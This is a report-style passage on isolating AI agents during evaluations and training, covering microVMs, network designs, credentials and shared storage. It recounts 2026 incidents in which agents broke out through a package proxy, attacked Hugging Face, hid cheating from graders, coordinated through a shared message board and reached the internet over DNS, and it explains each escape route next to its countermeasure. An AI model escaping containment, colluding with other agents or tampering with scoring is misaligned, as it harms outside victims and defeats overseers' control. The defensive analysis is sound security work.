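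Virtual machines on one host also share its processor, so a program in one may be able to infer data from another by measuring small differences in timing. Agache and colleagues recommend several countermeasures, such as turning off the feature that lets two programs run on one processor core at once. Some of these reduce performance. Operators can also weaken the separation to save memory. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer note that letting virtual machines share identical pieces of memory has enabled attacks between them.

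The most cautious arrangement is a virtual machine on a physical computer that serves only one evaluation. An agent that breaks through the hypervisor then controls a host with no other workloads on it, and must still get past the network controls to do further harm. If evaluators instead run the agent's code directly on the computer, they avoid the small overhead of virtualisation but lose a barrier. The agent may then be able to alter the firmware, and such a change can persist after an operator wipes the disk for the next user.

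The main drawback of dedicated hardware is idle capacity. Amazon promises its customers up to ten times as much processor time and memory as its machines contain, because most workloads are idle at any moment. An evaluator who reserves a whole machine for one agent gives up the savings from this sharing. Dedicated hardware therefore makes sense for a few high-risk tests but is hard to justify for thousands of routine ones.

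### The problem of graphics processors

Some tasks, such as training a small AI model, require a graphics processor inside the sandbox. Most do not, because the model under test runs outside the sandbox on its own hardware.

A program controls a graphics processor through a driver, a large and complex piece of software that runs partly in the kernel. A container shares the host's kernel, so giving it access to the processor lets the agent send complicated requests to additional host code. gVisor has the same problem, because its own kernel must pass requests to the host's driver to operate the processor.

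An operator can give a virtual machine the entire graphics card. The driver then runs in the virtual machine's own kernel, so a flaw in the driver does not directly expose the host. But the card can read and write the computer's main memory, so isolation now depends on a hardware unit that restricts which memory it can access. The card's firmware also becomes part of the trusted computing base, and the operator has to reset the card and clear its memory before the next sandbox uses it.

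The smallest microVMs avoid the problem by leaving out graphics processors. Amazon's engineers started from a monitor that Google wrote for Chrome OS and deleted its graphics driver along with other code they did not need. Agache and colleagues explained in 2020 that hardware was not yet ready to give thousands of short-lived virtual machines direct access to such devices. Performance figures are also scarce. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer's comparison covers processors, memory, disks and networks, but not graphics processors.

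An evaluator can reasonably use microVMs for most tasks and keep a small number of full virtual machines, each with its own graphics card, for the rest. Alternatively, a shared service can run graphics jobs for many sandboxes. This uses the hardware more efficiently, but the service runs code from every agent, so it must be isolated as strongly as the sandboxes are.

### The Inspect toolkit and the way back to the harness

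Inspect, AISI's testing software, lets an evaluator change the isolation without rewriting the harness. The harness runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, so it can work with any sandbox that has a suitable plugin. AISI released three plugins and a protocol for choosing the isolation a test needs. CAISI and the research organisations METR and Apollo Research have since adopted them for their own evaluations.

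The Docker Compose plugin runs one or more containers on a single machine, which suits simple tests and early development. The Kubernetes plugin uses the Kubernetes orchestrator to start and remove containers across many machines as demand changes. Switching to Kubernetes doesn't by itself strengthen the boundary between container and host, because ordinary Kubernetes containers still share a kernel with their host. An operator can add gVisor to strengthen that boundary, as in the health-care deployment. For high-risk evaluations, AISI offers the Proxmox plugin, which runs full virtual machines.

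UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists further options. One AISI plugin uses virtual machines rented from Amazon, and another organisation, Meridian, maintains plugins for the commercial sandbox services Modal and Daytona. The provider of a rented sandbox maintains its isolation, which can help a small team without security engineers. But the team then depends on the provider to fix flaws in time, and an escape could harm the provider's other customers.

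Whichever plugin is used, a flaw in the harness code that reads an agent's output could let the agent run its own code on the machine that controls the evaluation. OpenAI's investigation in 2026 suggests that this risk is already present. OpenAI found that models had sometimes tried to hide their cheating from automated graders by tampering with outputs and records, and had tried to insert code into the evaluator's container. None of the observed attempts to alter records affected the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors used.

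Amazon's Lambda, a service for running short programs, has a similar weak point. A manager on each host exchanges messages with a small program inside every microVM. Agache and colleagues say the message format matters for security because the manager serves many customers but has to read data from a microVM that one customer controls. Evaluators can likewise keep the message format simple and never execute anything that a sandbox returns. They can also run the harness in its own virtual machine, so that a successful attack on the harness does not expose the rest of the organisation.

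### OpenAI's move from containers to virtual machines

Before July 2026, OpenAI's research environment gave each run its own container. On 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, it began requiring a microVM for every workload in that environment. In the longer term, OpenAI plans to require virtual-machine-based sandboxes for all high-risk or untrusted model code, with separate network controls at the sandbox and cluster levels.

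Making every sandbox a separate microVM addresses a weakness that agents had already exploited. An agent could still take over the virtual machine around it, as two did on 9 July, but that machine would contain only the agent's own work.

The new requirement would not have prevented everything that happened that month. On 19 July, agents escaped from a container that belonged to the package service. They used a published flaw in the kernel that the container shared with its host to take control of the host. The requirement applies to sandboxes, so it does not protect a supporting service that still runs in an ordinary container. OpenAI's plan therefore includes isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can reach. Stronger sandboxes also would not have closed the package service's own route to the internet.

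### Cost in proportion to the length of a run

Start-up time matters little in long evaluations. A delay of 2.4 seconds is 0.4% of a ten-minute run and less than 0.01% of the 15-hour runs in AISI's Zero Energy test. So for the security tests that most need strong isolation, a microVM's start-up delay is hardly a reason to use a plain container.

Start-up time matters more in training, where a model may need a fresh sandbox for each of many short tasks. *Sandlock* gives the example of a 50-millisecond command, which takes far less time to run than a microVM takes to start. Operators can avoid this delay by starting some microVMs in advance. The number they need on average is the rate at which they create sandboxes multiplied by the start-up time, so ten new sandboxes per second at 2.4 seconds each require 24 spares. They can also return a used sandbox to an earlier state instead of starting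 a new one. Rashidi describes DeltaBox, which does this in less than ten milliseconds by saving only what has changed.

The table lists each design's overheads and the components it shares with the host. Start-up times are in seconds, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Design | Shared with the host | What must fail to expose the host | Start to exit, van Rijn and Rellermeyer | Complete container start, *Goldilocks Isolation* | Other costs |
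|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The kernel | The kernel or a setting | 0.1 | 0.57 | About 10% of network speed |
| gVisor | The kernel, through a small set of calls | The Sentry, then the kernel | 0.19 | 0.68 | Slower file access; some programs do not run |
| Kata Containers | KVM, the monitor and shared files | KVM or the monitor | 0.6 | 1.9 | About 25% of network speed; slow disk with older file sharing |
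| Firecracker | KVM and a small monitor | KVM, or the monitor and its jailer | 0.35 | 2.4 | 3 MB per monitor, plus the additional kernel; slower disk and network |
| Full virtual machine (QEMU) | KVM and a large monitor | KVM or the monitor | Under 0.35 with a minimal system | – | 131 MB per monitor, plus the additional kernel; about 25% of network speed |
| Dedicated machine | No other workloads; firmware passes to the next user | Network controls, for harm beyond the machine | – | – | Idle capacity |

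## Controlling what the sandbox can reach over the network

A microVM can keep an agent off its host, but it doesn't restrict network connections that the operator has allowed. Evaluators have roughly seven ways to set up a sandbox's network, ranging from no connection at all to unrestricted internet access. Each looser setting makes more tasks possible but also lets the agent reach more software and eventually other people's systems.

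### From no network to the open internet

The strictest setting gives the sandbox no network connection. The agent works only with files that the harness has copied in, which is enough for most programming exercises, data analysis and puzzles. This setting also suits many hacking exercises, since the evaluator can put the agent and its target on a private network with no outside connection. To reach anything outside, the agent would have to break through the host or the harness.

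Closing the network can make a task impossible, and an agent may then try to get around the restriction through whatever is still open. On 8 May 2026, OpenAI gave an agent in a training run a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. OpenAI had not intended the files to be out of reach, but the agent had no internet access and could not get them. After reasoning about the problem for a long time, the agent tried to reach the files through the package proxy, and failed. Evaluators who close a network therefore need to check that an agent can still solve each task without network access.

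A test author can also keep the sandbox offline but install the packages a task is likely to need in its disk image beforehand. Preparing the image takes an internet connection, but no agent is running then. This suits coding and security tasks whose tools the author can foresee. An agent that would have chosen a different library has to do without it, which can lower its score. The exposure is almost the same as in an offline sandbox without added packages. A malicious package could get into the image while the author prepares it, but it would have no way to connect to the outside once the test began.

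A fixed offline mirror gives the agent more choice. It is an internal server that holds a copy of a package registry, the public collection from which programmers download software, as it stood on a certain date. The agent can install anything in the copy, so the mirror supports open-ended software projects, and every run gets the same versions. An agent that took over the mirror might interfere with other sandboxes that use it, but it would not gain internet access, because the mirror has none. The drawbacks are that a large registry needs a lot of storage and that the agent cannot install packages released after the copy was made.

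A live package proxy removes these drawbacks by fetching packages on demand, so it supports almost any software task with current versions. It needs its own internet connection.

A filtered web cache does the same for web pages, under rules that the operator sets centrally. Tests of research or browsing skills need something like it. The exposure depends on whether the cache only delivers pages or also forwards requests that change websites. On 26 May, agents in an OpenAI research workload found publicly exposed access tokens for Hugging Face. They used the tokens through OpenAI's web cache to create content on Hugging Face, including a small relay to other sites. A cache that served only stored pages could not have forwarded those requests. Even a read-only live cache can let an agent send messages out, because it sends the address of each requested page to an outside server and the address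 can contain a message.

An allowlist lets the sandbox connect directly to a few named outside destinations, which suits a task that needs a particular live service, such as a code-hosting site. A site that only publishes documentation adds little risk, but one that lets visitors upload files, run programs or fetch other pages adds a great deal. OpenAI found that its agents used public text-sharing sites, screenshot services and similar tools in July without breaking into any of them. An allowlist that included such a service could come close to open internet access, while one with a single static site would be stricter than a live web cache.

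Open internet access lets evaluators test an agent on real websites and with the tools a real attacker would have. It also exposes everyone with a system online to the agent's actions. The evaluator then depends on the agent's restraint and on how quickly someone can stop the run.

### How a permitted service extends the agent's reach

A live package proxy can undo a block on internet access, because the proxy itself is online:

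- sandbox → internet: blocked
- sandbox → package proxy: permitted
- package proxy → internet: permitted
- sandbox → package proxy → internet: open to an agent that controls the proxy

This is transitive access. The agent may not need full control of the proxy, because a flaw that lets it choose where the proxy sends a request can be enough. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65924* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, records a flaw of this kind in the proxy software that OpenAI used and rates it as medium, at 6.5 out of 10. The score doesn't account for how a particular organisation uses the software, so a medium flaw can still let an agent reach the internet if the proxy is the only barrier.

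People who write allowlists usually ask what data could leave through each entry. GitLab, which makes software-development tools, argues in *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) that they should also ask what each entry can itself contact. The same question applies to any system that runs untrusted code behind a list of permitted destinations, such as the servers companies use to build and test their software automatically.

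Engineers can check a design by drawing every system as a point and every permitted connection as an arrow from the system that opens it. The agent could potentially reach any system that the arrows lead to from the sandbox. To reach the internet, it would have to subvert each system between the sandbox and the internet on the shortest path. With a live package proxy, there is one such system. The drawing has to include services that the operator added for other reasons, such as logging or looking up addresses, because an agent can use those connections too.

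### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Sandboxes in OpenAI's research environment got their software from Artifactory, a JFrog package proxy that OpenAI ran on its own machines. This limited outside connections and made installation more reliable. OpenAI wanted its network controls to prevent unauthorised outbound traffic and connections to forbidden destinations, and to show which model had contacted which destination.

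The design relied on the sandbox having no direct internet connection, but this kept it off the internet only as long as the proxy did nothing except fetch packages. OpenAI had given the proxy internet access only to download packages, but nothing effectively restricted it to that. JFrog confirmed that previously unknown flaws in customer-run installations could give unintended internet access.

From 8 July 2026, agents working on the ExploitGym benchmark reached the internet through the proxy. They suspected that Hugging Face might store solutions to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they used exposed credentials and further flaws to break into parts of its production systems.

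Hugging Face suffered the most harm. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the servers that process its datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists two other victims, a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user of a service that OpenAI did not identify. The Modal customer had put an application online that required no login, and an agent took it over and used it as a base. Modal said its own platform remained secure. OpenAI counted four affected accounts on four outside services. Agents used one as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the other two. They also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, but the company reported no effect on its customers' data.

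Accounts of the escape differ on how quickly it happened. On 12 August, GitLab described an agent that escaped within an hour. OpenAI's technical report, published two weeks later, dates the first unauthorised internet access through the proxy to 26 May, six weeks before the July escape. The main model in the incident had also been in training while such access was available. The one-hour figure is therefore a poor guide to how long an agent without that experience would need. The earlier access suggests that an organisation that finds one unauthorised connection should assume agents have already found others.

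### Making a package proxy safer

A sandbox that installs packages only needs to download files. GitLab recommends blocking the proxy's other functions, such as administration, configuration and credential renewal. This shrinks the attack surface without disrupting legitimate tasks, which don't use those functions.

This measure has limits, as OpenAI found. On 5 and 6 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the proxy, the company blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the types of request that agents could send, but agents had internet access again by 8 July. The proxy is there to fetch files from elsewhere, so an operator cannot switch that function off without replacing the proxy.

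GitLab advises operators to let the proxy connect only to the registries it serves. An agent that took over the proxy could then reach only those registries. A firewall on a separate system has to enforce this limit, because an agent that controls the proxy could change any setting stored on it. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, recommends more generally in *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) that outbound connections be restricted to what is necessary.

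Registries can still be risky destinations because outsiders can publish software on many of them. From 9 July, agents used an account on an outside software-storage service to place an altered file in OpenAI's proxy under a trusted name. OpenAI found no evidence that any of its systems ran the file. A firewall rule that permitted the storage service would not have prevented the substitution. Operators can protect against this by having each sandbox request software by its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and reject any file whose fingerprint differs.

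GitLab also advises operators to treat any internal service that an untrusted workload can reach as if it faced the internet. Such a service needs strong authentication, prompt updates and close monitoring, even if no outsider can connect to it. Many organisations protect internal services less carefully because they trust everyone on the internal network, but that trust is misplaced when a sandboxed agent can reach those services.

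Replacing the proxy with a static store removes the problem at its source. One program with internet access downloads and checks packages, then copies them to a store from which the sandboxes read. Every connection to the store comes from outside it:

- sandbox → store
- downloader → store
- downloader → internet

No chain of permitted connections leads from the sandbox to the internet, and an agent that took over the store would find no outbound connection there. The agent might still try to attack the downloader through the store's replies, so the downloader should read as little as possible from the store. This design causes delays because a package that hasn't been copied to the store is unavailable until the next update. For a test with a known set of tasks, the operator can reduce these delays by first running the tasks with a less capable model and recording which packages it requests.

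### OpenAI's new network design

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked all outbound traffic from its research sandboxes, and it later removed the package proxy from that environment. In August, it described the design that would replace these emergency measures. Research clusters, the groups of machines that run the workloads, may now contact only a tightly controlled set of approved destinations. OpenAI is also closing indirect routes through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links.

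Technical controls prevent high-risk or untrusted workloads from getting direct or transitive internet access. These workloads may use only a service that supplies cached internet content, and only where a specific workflow needs it. Other research workloads can use the same service, and OpenAI may allow them to fetch live pages in individual cases. If one installation both serves high-risk workloads and fetches live pages for others, an agent that took it over could use its live connection to reach the internet. Running a separate installation for high-risk workloads would avoid this.

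OpenAI also put network controls at two levels, the individual sandbox and the cluster around it. A rule inside the sandbox's virtual machine is of little use once an agent controls that machine, but a gateway elsewhere in the cluster can still block the traffic, as OpenAI's outbound controls did on 9 July. The sandbox-level rule is still useful because it can be much narrower, allowing only what one task needs, while the cluster has to allow everything that any of its tasks needs.

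The new design also aims to stop workloads from altering their own boundaries. On 19 July, agents gained administrator rights over a research cluster and then used cloud credentials to create new entry points from the internet, which may have exposed some internal systems. Controls on outbound traffic alone do not address this, because the new connections would have come from outside. OpenAI has added protections to its gateways and firewalls against changes by a workload or a compromised service, and has blocked the creation of such entry points.

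TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the head of the software company Coder, describes a scale for how firmly a boundary holds, from 0 for no enforcement to 4 for a limit built into the structure of the system. At level 1, a program can ignore the rule, such as a setting that directs its traffic through a proxy. At level 2, the program cannot get around the rule from inside, but an operator can change it. At level 3, the kernel enforces the rule and nobody can reverse it once it is in place. A firewall that administrators can reconfigure is at level 2, so it offers much less protection against an agent that has obtained an administrator's credentials.

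The same opinion piece blames escapes on poorly built sandboxes and argues that a properly configured one would have changed how the July incident unfolded. That is partly right, since limiting the proxy's own connections would have closed the route the agents used. But OpenAI's block on direct connections was strong enough to stop an agent that controlled its own virtual machine. A score for that block alone would not have reflected what the proxy could reach.

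### A gap that remained in September

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training environment that was meant to be offline reached the internet through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as "example.org" into numerical addresses. A lookup for an outside name normally goes to an outside server, which sends back an answer, so DNS can carry small amounts of data both ways even when the operator has blocked all other traffic. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, the environment's DNS server was misconfigured and forwarded lookups to the outside. The agent was trying to identify the author of a blog post after its search tool had returned nothing useful. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that the agent sent at least 20 queries to a public chatbot, including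 one asking for the capital of France.

The known harm was slight, but as in July, the sandbox could not contact the internet while a service it was allowed to use could. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI's later analysis found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through DNS.

OpenAI added blocks at two independent levels, either of which should prevent a repeat. It also limited DNS lookups to approved names and record types. A sandbox with no permitted outside destinations could go further and use a DNS server that answers only for internal names and has no outside connection.

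### An offline copy of the web

OpenAI paused frontier training after the September incident and resumed it on 1 October without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, calls the replacement an "offline world". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes it as indexed and cached web material that agents can use through browsers and other tools without connecting to live sites. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports that Anthropic had also begun restricting internet access for its newest models.

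Besides improving safety, an offline copy makes evaluations more consistent, because every model sees the same pages and changes to a website do not affect scores. The evaluator can also remove published solutions to the test. CAISI found that models had looked up such solutions in earlier evaluations. An offline copy is less suitable for tasks that depend on current information or on another person's reply. An evaluator can simulate an online shop or a booking form, but somebody has to build each simulation, and a capable model may notice that it is not real.

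OpenAI considers live internet access unnecessary for training and "most evaluation", though Engadget's account does not identify the exceptions. It plans to keep access restricted until better safeguards justify widening it, but has not specified what those safeguards must achieve.

### Whether to disconnect completely

After each incident, many people asked why developers did not disconnect their models from outside networks. A full air gap means that no physical cable or radio link connects the isolated computers to an outside network. OpenAI's current system does not have a full air gap because the company needs some outside connections to run and monitor its experiments. Its network and cloud perimeters, described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), do cut the whole cluster off from the live internet.

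Those remaining connections are the best argument for an air gap. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after July the company kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. It then assigned teams of AI agents to attack the environment, and the agents gained some internet access through flaws in nearly all of these services. OpenAI had these flaws even though it had already reduced the number of connections and knew that agents might attack them, so other organisations should expect flaws in nearly all of their remaining services too.

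People can carry static package stores and offline copies of web pages across an air gap on storage devices, which answers most of the common objection that agents need this material. Tests on live services are an exception, but any strict boundary rules them out, whether or not it is physical.

The staff who run the experiments are harder to accommodate. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that air-gapping AI data centres would mean stationing research teams at them. He doubted that the extra security would justify the cost and added work. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI wrote in September that training needs many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. The engineer still thought that developers could solve the problem of secure sandboxing.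 OpenAI chose a weaker form of separation, but still reported that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

These objections apply mainly to training at a large developer. A single high-risk evaluation may involve a handful of people and a fixed set of tasks, so working on site for a few weeks could be reasonable. The obstacle is that the model must also run inside a complete air gap, and that takes specialised hardware and a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Developers guard the weights of their best models closely, and outside evaluators usually reach those models over the internet. A full air gap is therefore practical for outside evaluators only with models whose weights are public, or on the developer's premises.

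An evaluator can still keep the sandbox itself offline, because the harness communicates with the model on its behalf. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026) describes this separation in OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, where it also keeps credentials out of the environment in which the model's code runs. The harness opens both connections:

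- harness → sandbox
- harness → model service

The sandbox cannot open a connection to the harness or the model service. It can only return output, so an agent would need a flaw in the harness to get further. A firewall should therefore allow the harness to connect only to the model service's address. The evaluator also has to switch off any web search built into the model service, since those searches run on the provider's internet-connected machines. Some agent programs call the model from inside the sandbox. They need a relay that forwards only requests to the model, and that relay is another service an agent could attack.

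For most evaluations, an offline sandbox with static stores and a tightly restricted harness offers much of the protection of an air gap without moving the staff or the model. Its protection against the newest models is less certain. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement that OpenAI's attacking agents found no route to the internet that "they could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". A difficult or conspicuous route could still exist. The result also comes from the company's own tests, and Diario TI reports that outside evaluators have not verified all of the fixes. A developer that expects its next model to be much better at finding flaws therefore has reason to consider a physical gap for its few most dangerous tests, which would require relocating few staff.

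## Credentials, shared storage and information left in the environment

Cutting a sandbox off from the internet does not separate it from other sandboxes, which often share its package store, credentials and machines. OpenAI intends most of its agents to work in isolation during training and evaluation, but in 2026 agents contacted each other through the package proxy.

Contact between runs is dangerous because an escape may take several discoveries, and runs that share information can combine theirs. Suppose an escape takes three discoveries, and each run has an independent 1% chance of making each one. A run that works alone has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three, so the chance that at least one of 1,200 isolated runs escapes is about 0.12%. If the runs can share what they learn, no single run has to make all three discoveries. The chance that at least one of the 1,200 runs makes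 a given discovery is 1 − 0.99^1200, or more than 99.999%, so an escape is almost certain. Real discoveries are rarely independent, and agents may misread or distrust each other's notes, but a shared channel can still remove most of the protection that a series of barriers provides.

Contact between agents also spoils the measurement, because the score no longer shows what one agent can do alone. An evaluator who repeats a task ten times normally treats the results as ten separate attempts. In July, however, some OpenAI agents with identical tasks formed teams, and others risked failing their own task to gather information for the group.

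### Shared and single-run credentials

A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a service who is making a request. The table compares a credential that 1,000 runs share for a year with one that an identity service issues to a single 15-hour run.

| | Shared for a year | Issued for one run |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Everything that any of the 1,000 runs needs | Only what one task needs |
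| Useful life of a stolen copy | Up to a year | At most 15 hours |
| What the log records | One of 1,000 runs made the request | Which run made the request |
| Effect of withdrawing it | All the runs that still use it lose access | One run loses access |

Short-lived credentials do not help if the service that checks them has a flaw. On 26 June, OpenAI's agents used a flaw in Artifactory, the package proxy, to turn an ordinary shared credential into an administrator's. A credential issued for a single run might have worked just as well as a starting point, but investigators could have used it to identify which run to stop.

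### How a package store became a message board

The earliest agent-written file that OpenAI has found in its package store dates from 20 April 2026. On 12 May, an agent whose task required an unavailable file left a note in the store asking others to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes, and over time agents began to use them to exchange requests and information. The credential that many workloads shared for installing packages also allowed them to write files, so the agents did not need to exploit a flaw.

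OpenAI rebuilt the store on 5 and 6 July and removed the shared credential from new workloads, but by 8 July agents had a new message board, where they wrote messages in folder names instead of files. Agents needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages to do this, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Artifactory is not designed to hide users' activity from each other, so agents could see what others were downloading even before anyone had left a message. By the end of 13 July, according to the same investigation, conducted for METR, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

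Agents used the board to share credentials as well as ideas. On 10 July, an agent posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials that it had found in a public dataset, which made them available to agents in later evaluations. An evaluator who examined each run separately could have missed the connection, because the agents that used the credentials were in different runs from the agent that found them.

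Material could also outlast the run that left it. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found a signing key, the secret that Artifactory used to mark credentials as genuine. Earlier agents had left the encrypted key, along with what was needed to decrypt and use it, in a part of the store that anyone on the network could read without logging in. The new agents used the key to make themselves a valid administrator credential. They could make another whenever they needed one, so they did not have to keep a program running in the store to retain access.

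OpenAI could have prevented this reuse by erasing the stored files or replacing the signing key. It did not yet know that agents had taken the key about a week earlier, so it would have replaced the key in time only if a routine replacement had been due. On 9 July, the agents had also obtained access tokens that were valid for a year, but their later attempts to use this access to gain administrator rights failed.

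### What an agent can learn from its surroundings

Names, settings and certificates in a sandbox can reveal a good deal even when nobody has left a secret there. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which researchers placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on their own platform and asked it to learn as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it. At first, they blocked all connections out of the sandbox except those to internal proxies for language models.

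The agent identified AISI by name from web addresses in the network settings and worked out an employee's full name from a username in the DNS settings. It determined the cloud provider and the type of machine from hardware identifiers and version numbers. It also used its own configuration files to reconstruct how AISI routed and authenticated its requests to models.

AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, and the agent repeatedly found another way to recover the same information. *How OpenClaw Escaped Its Sandbox Without Escaping* (Pignati, 2026), an article for the security company NeuralTrust, describes the fixes. AISI first replaced the identifying DNS entries with generic ones and gave the agent dummy keys, which a proxy exchanged for real ones outside the agent's reach. The agent then connected directly to the services behind the proxy and found AISI's name in their certificates,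 the documents that prove a server's identity. AISI responded with firewall rules that forced all the agent's traffic through the proxy.

The proxy still allowed the agent to request the list of available models, which returned more than a thousand names of models that AISI had adapted for its research. The names were descriptive enough for the agent to reconstruct an accurate timeline of the institute's research themes. AISI then limited the proxy to requests that generate text and blocked those that return lists or other background information.

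Pignati reports that the real keys the agent found in the first round were short-lived and narrowly limited, so the main loss was information rather than access. An agent could still use such information to find weak points in the environment. It could also include the information in a request to an outside service, since many of AISI's evaluations let agents contact them.

The agent also concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. This could distort the results, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently or deliberately perform badly (sandbagging). The researchers had asked the agent for this information, so the experiment does not show how often agents look for it on their own. But the July agents studied their surroundings at length without being asked, so evaluators should expect this behaviour at least when a task is very hard or impossible.

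### One identity for each run

The most direct remedy for shared credentials is to give every run its own identity, with access only to the files and services its task requires. Agents often start with much more access than that. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user, so an agent started by a researcher may be able to open everything the researcher can.

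The machine running the sandbox also has an identity, and cloud providers let programs on that machine use it to request credentials. The speaker in an OpenAI talk, quoted by the software developer Willison, says that agents obtained cloud credentials this way and exploited service accounts with too many permissions. NVIDIA's agent software NemoClaw disables these requests inside its sandboxes. NVIDIA cautions that this setting covers only one kind of credential and that stored keys, login tokens and several other kinds still work, so an operator has to check for each kind separately.

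Giving each run its own identity makes debugging easier because every log entry can be traced to a run. It also makes the identity service busier and more critical. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments, and each would have needed a credential at the start and perhaps a renewal during a long run. If the identity service fails, new runs cannot start and long ones may lose access. Issuing each run a credential that lasts for its maximum length avoids renewals, but a stolen copy then stays useful for longer.

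### Stores that carry no messages

Sandboxes should not be able to write to a package store, but removing write permission may not be enough. A live proxy saves copies of what its users request, so even a read request can change what other users see. The second message board shows that such side effects can carry messages. The static package store described in the previous section is safer because only the downloader can change it, provided that sandboxes also cannot see its logs or lists of recent requests.

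Separate caches for each run would also close this channel, but they waste storage and time. If 1,000 runs each install the same 500 megabytes of packages, separate caches fetch 500 gigabytes in total, while a shared cache fetches 500 megabytes once. Operators can avoid most of this duplication by filling a shared read-only store in advance and giving each run a private area for its files. The harness can collect results from these private areas, so the runs do not need a common folder.

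Even agents that are perfectly separated inside the network can communicate if they can use public websites. Paubox reports that in the AISI tests with open internet access, one model left notes for another on the code-hosting site GitHub.

### Destroying and rebuilding the environment

Inspect already removes each container after its task, but the services around the containers often keep running for months. A disposable environment replaces these services as well, or at least erases their storage, user accounts and keys between groups of runs. Operators also have to change the design. In early July, OpenAI's rebuilt store still let one run see another's activity, so agents soon had a new board. Later that month, OpenAI began a fuller rebuild that included the compromised cluster, its database and its storage.

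Each rebuild empties the caches, so the first runs afterwards are slower. The bigger drawback is that failures become harder to debug, because the files that explain them are deleted with the environment. For this reason, on 5 July OpenAI preserved the storage of its compromised package store. Investigators need such copies, but the copies may contain working keys and messages from earlier agents, so they belong where no sandbox can read them.

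Long projects also need a way to survive the loss of a machine. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system for agents that research AI training. The system saves the agent's files, notes, test results and other records to permanent storage as they are written. If the cloud provider takes back a machine, the operator restarts the session on another one and the agent continues from its saved records. This also brings back anything harmful the agent left in its files. An operator can accept that within one run but should never restore those files into a different run.

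### Keeping secrets outside the sandbox

An agent cannot copy a key that is not in its sandbox. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that, for one of the agent products it covers, 12 of 14 attempts to obtain credentials succeeded. The credentials were in places such as password files and the settings of running programs.

The health-care deployment in *Caging the Agents* keeps all keys in a separate container beside each agent. The agent sends requests without a key to a proxy in that container, which adds the key and forwards them. An audit of the previous setup had found credentials scattered across start-up scripts, workspace files and configuration files that any user could read. The proxy also limits the number, size and destinations of requests.

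*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested a similar design with 16 probes, and all gave the expected result. In one, a program logged in to GitHub successfully although neither the program nor the request it had prepared contained a credential. Other probes searched the sandbox's settings and likely storage locations and found no secrets. These results are evidence that the design works as intended, but only weak evidence that it withstands attack, because a determined agent would make far more than 16 probes.

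An agent can misuse a key it never sees by sending requests through the proxy. The list of AISI's models leaked this way. Operators therefore need to restrict the kinds of request the proxy accepts as well as their destinations. They should also preferably run the proxy on a separate machine, since a container beside the agent may share the agent's kernel. Using a proxy adds some delay to each request and complicates debugging, because a failed login may be caused by a proxy that the test's author cannot inspect from the sandbox.

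### Neutral names and certificates

An operator can name machines, accounts and models with random codes and use certificates that do not mention the organisation. This barely affects speed, but engineers need a list, stored elsewhere, to identify what a log entry refers to. It also cannot hide everything, and AISI warns that an agent can infer from the emptiness of a stripped environment that it is in a test. Ordinary but fictitious names may therefore work better than none, although somebody has to keep them consistent.

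### Storing the answers elsewhere

Scoring software and answers need the same separation from the agent as credentials do. *ReproBAIT* (2026), a benchmark that asks coding agents to rebuild biological AI tools, runs the agent and the scorer in separate environments. The scorer first stops all of the agent's processes so that they cannot keep changing the submission. It then runs the submitted tool under an account that cannot read the answers, and compares the files' cryptographic fingerprints before and after to detect changes. *Athanor* also scores outside the sandbox. It gives the agent results from a set of practice tests but keeps a second set hidden.

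These measures require more hardware and give agents less feedback. Each environment in *ReproBAIT* has its own graphics processor, for example, and an agent that sees no detailed scores cannot use them to correct its work. Test authors also find it harder to trace a scoring error when the submission and the scorer run in different places.

Storing answers separately does not protect them if an agent can calculate them. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) notes that agents could derive the correct flags in ExploitGym, the benchmark used in July, from its published code. Wijk and colleagues found that agents on the message board had worked out the method within hours, and that it relied on the benchmark's default starting value. Using a new secret value for each run would probably have blocked the method, though engineers would have needed a record of each value to reproduce a result.

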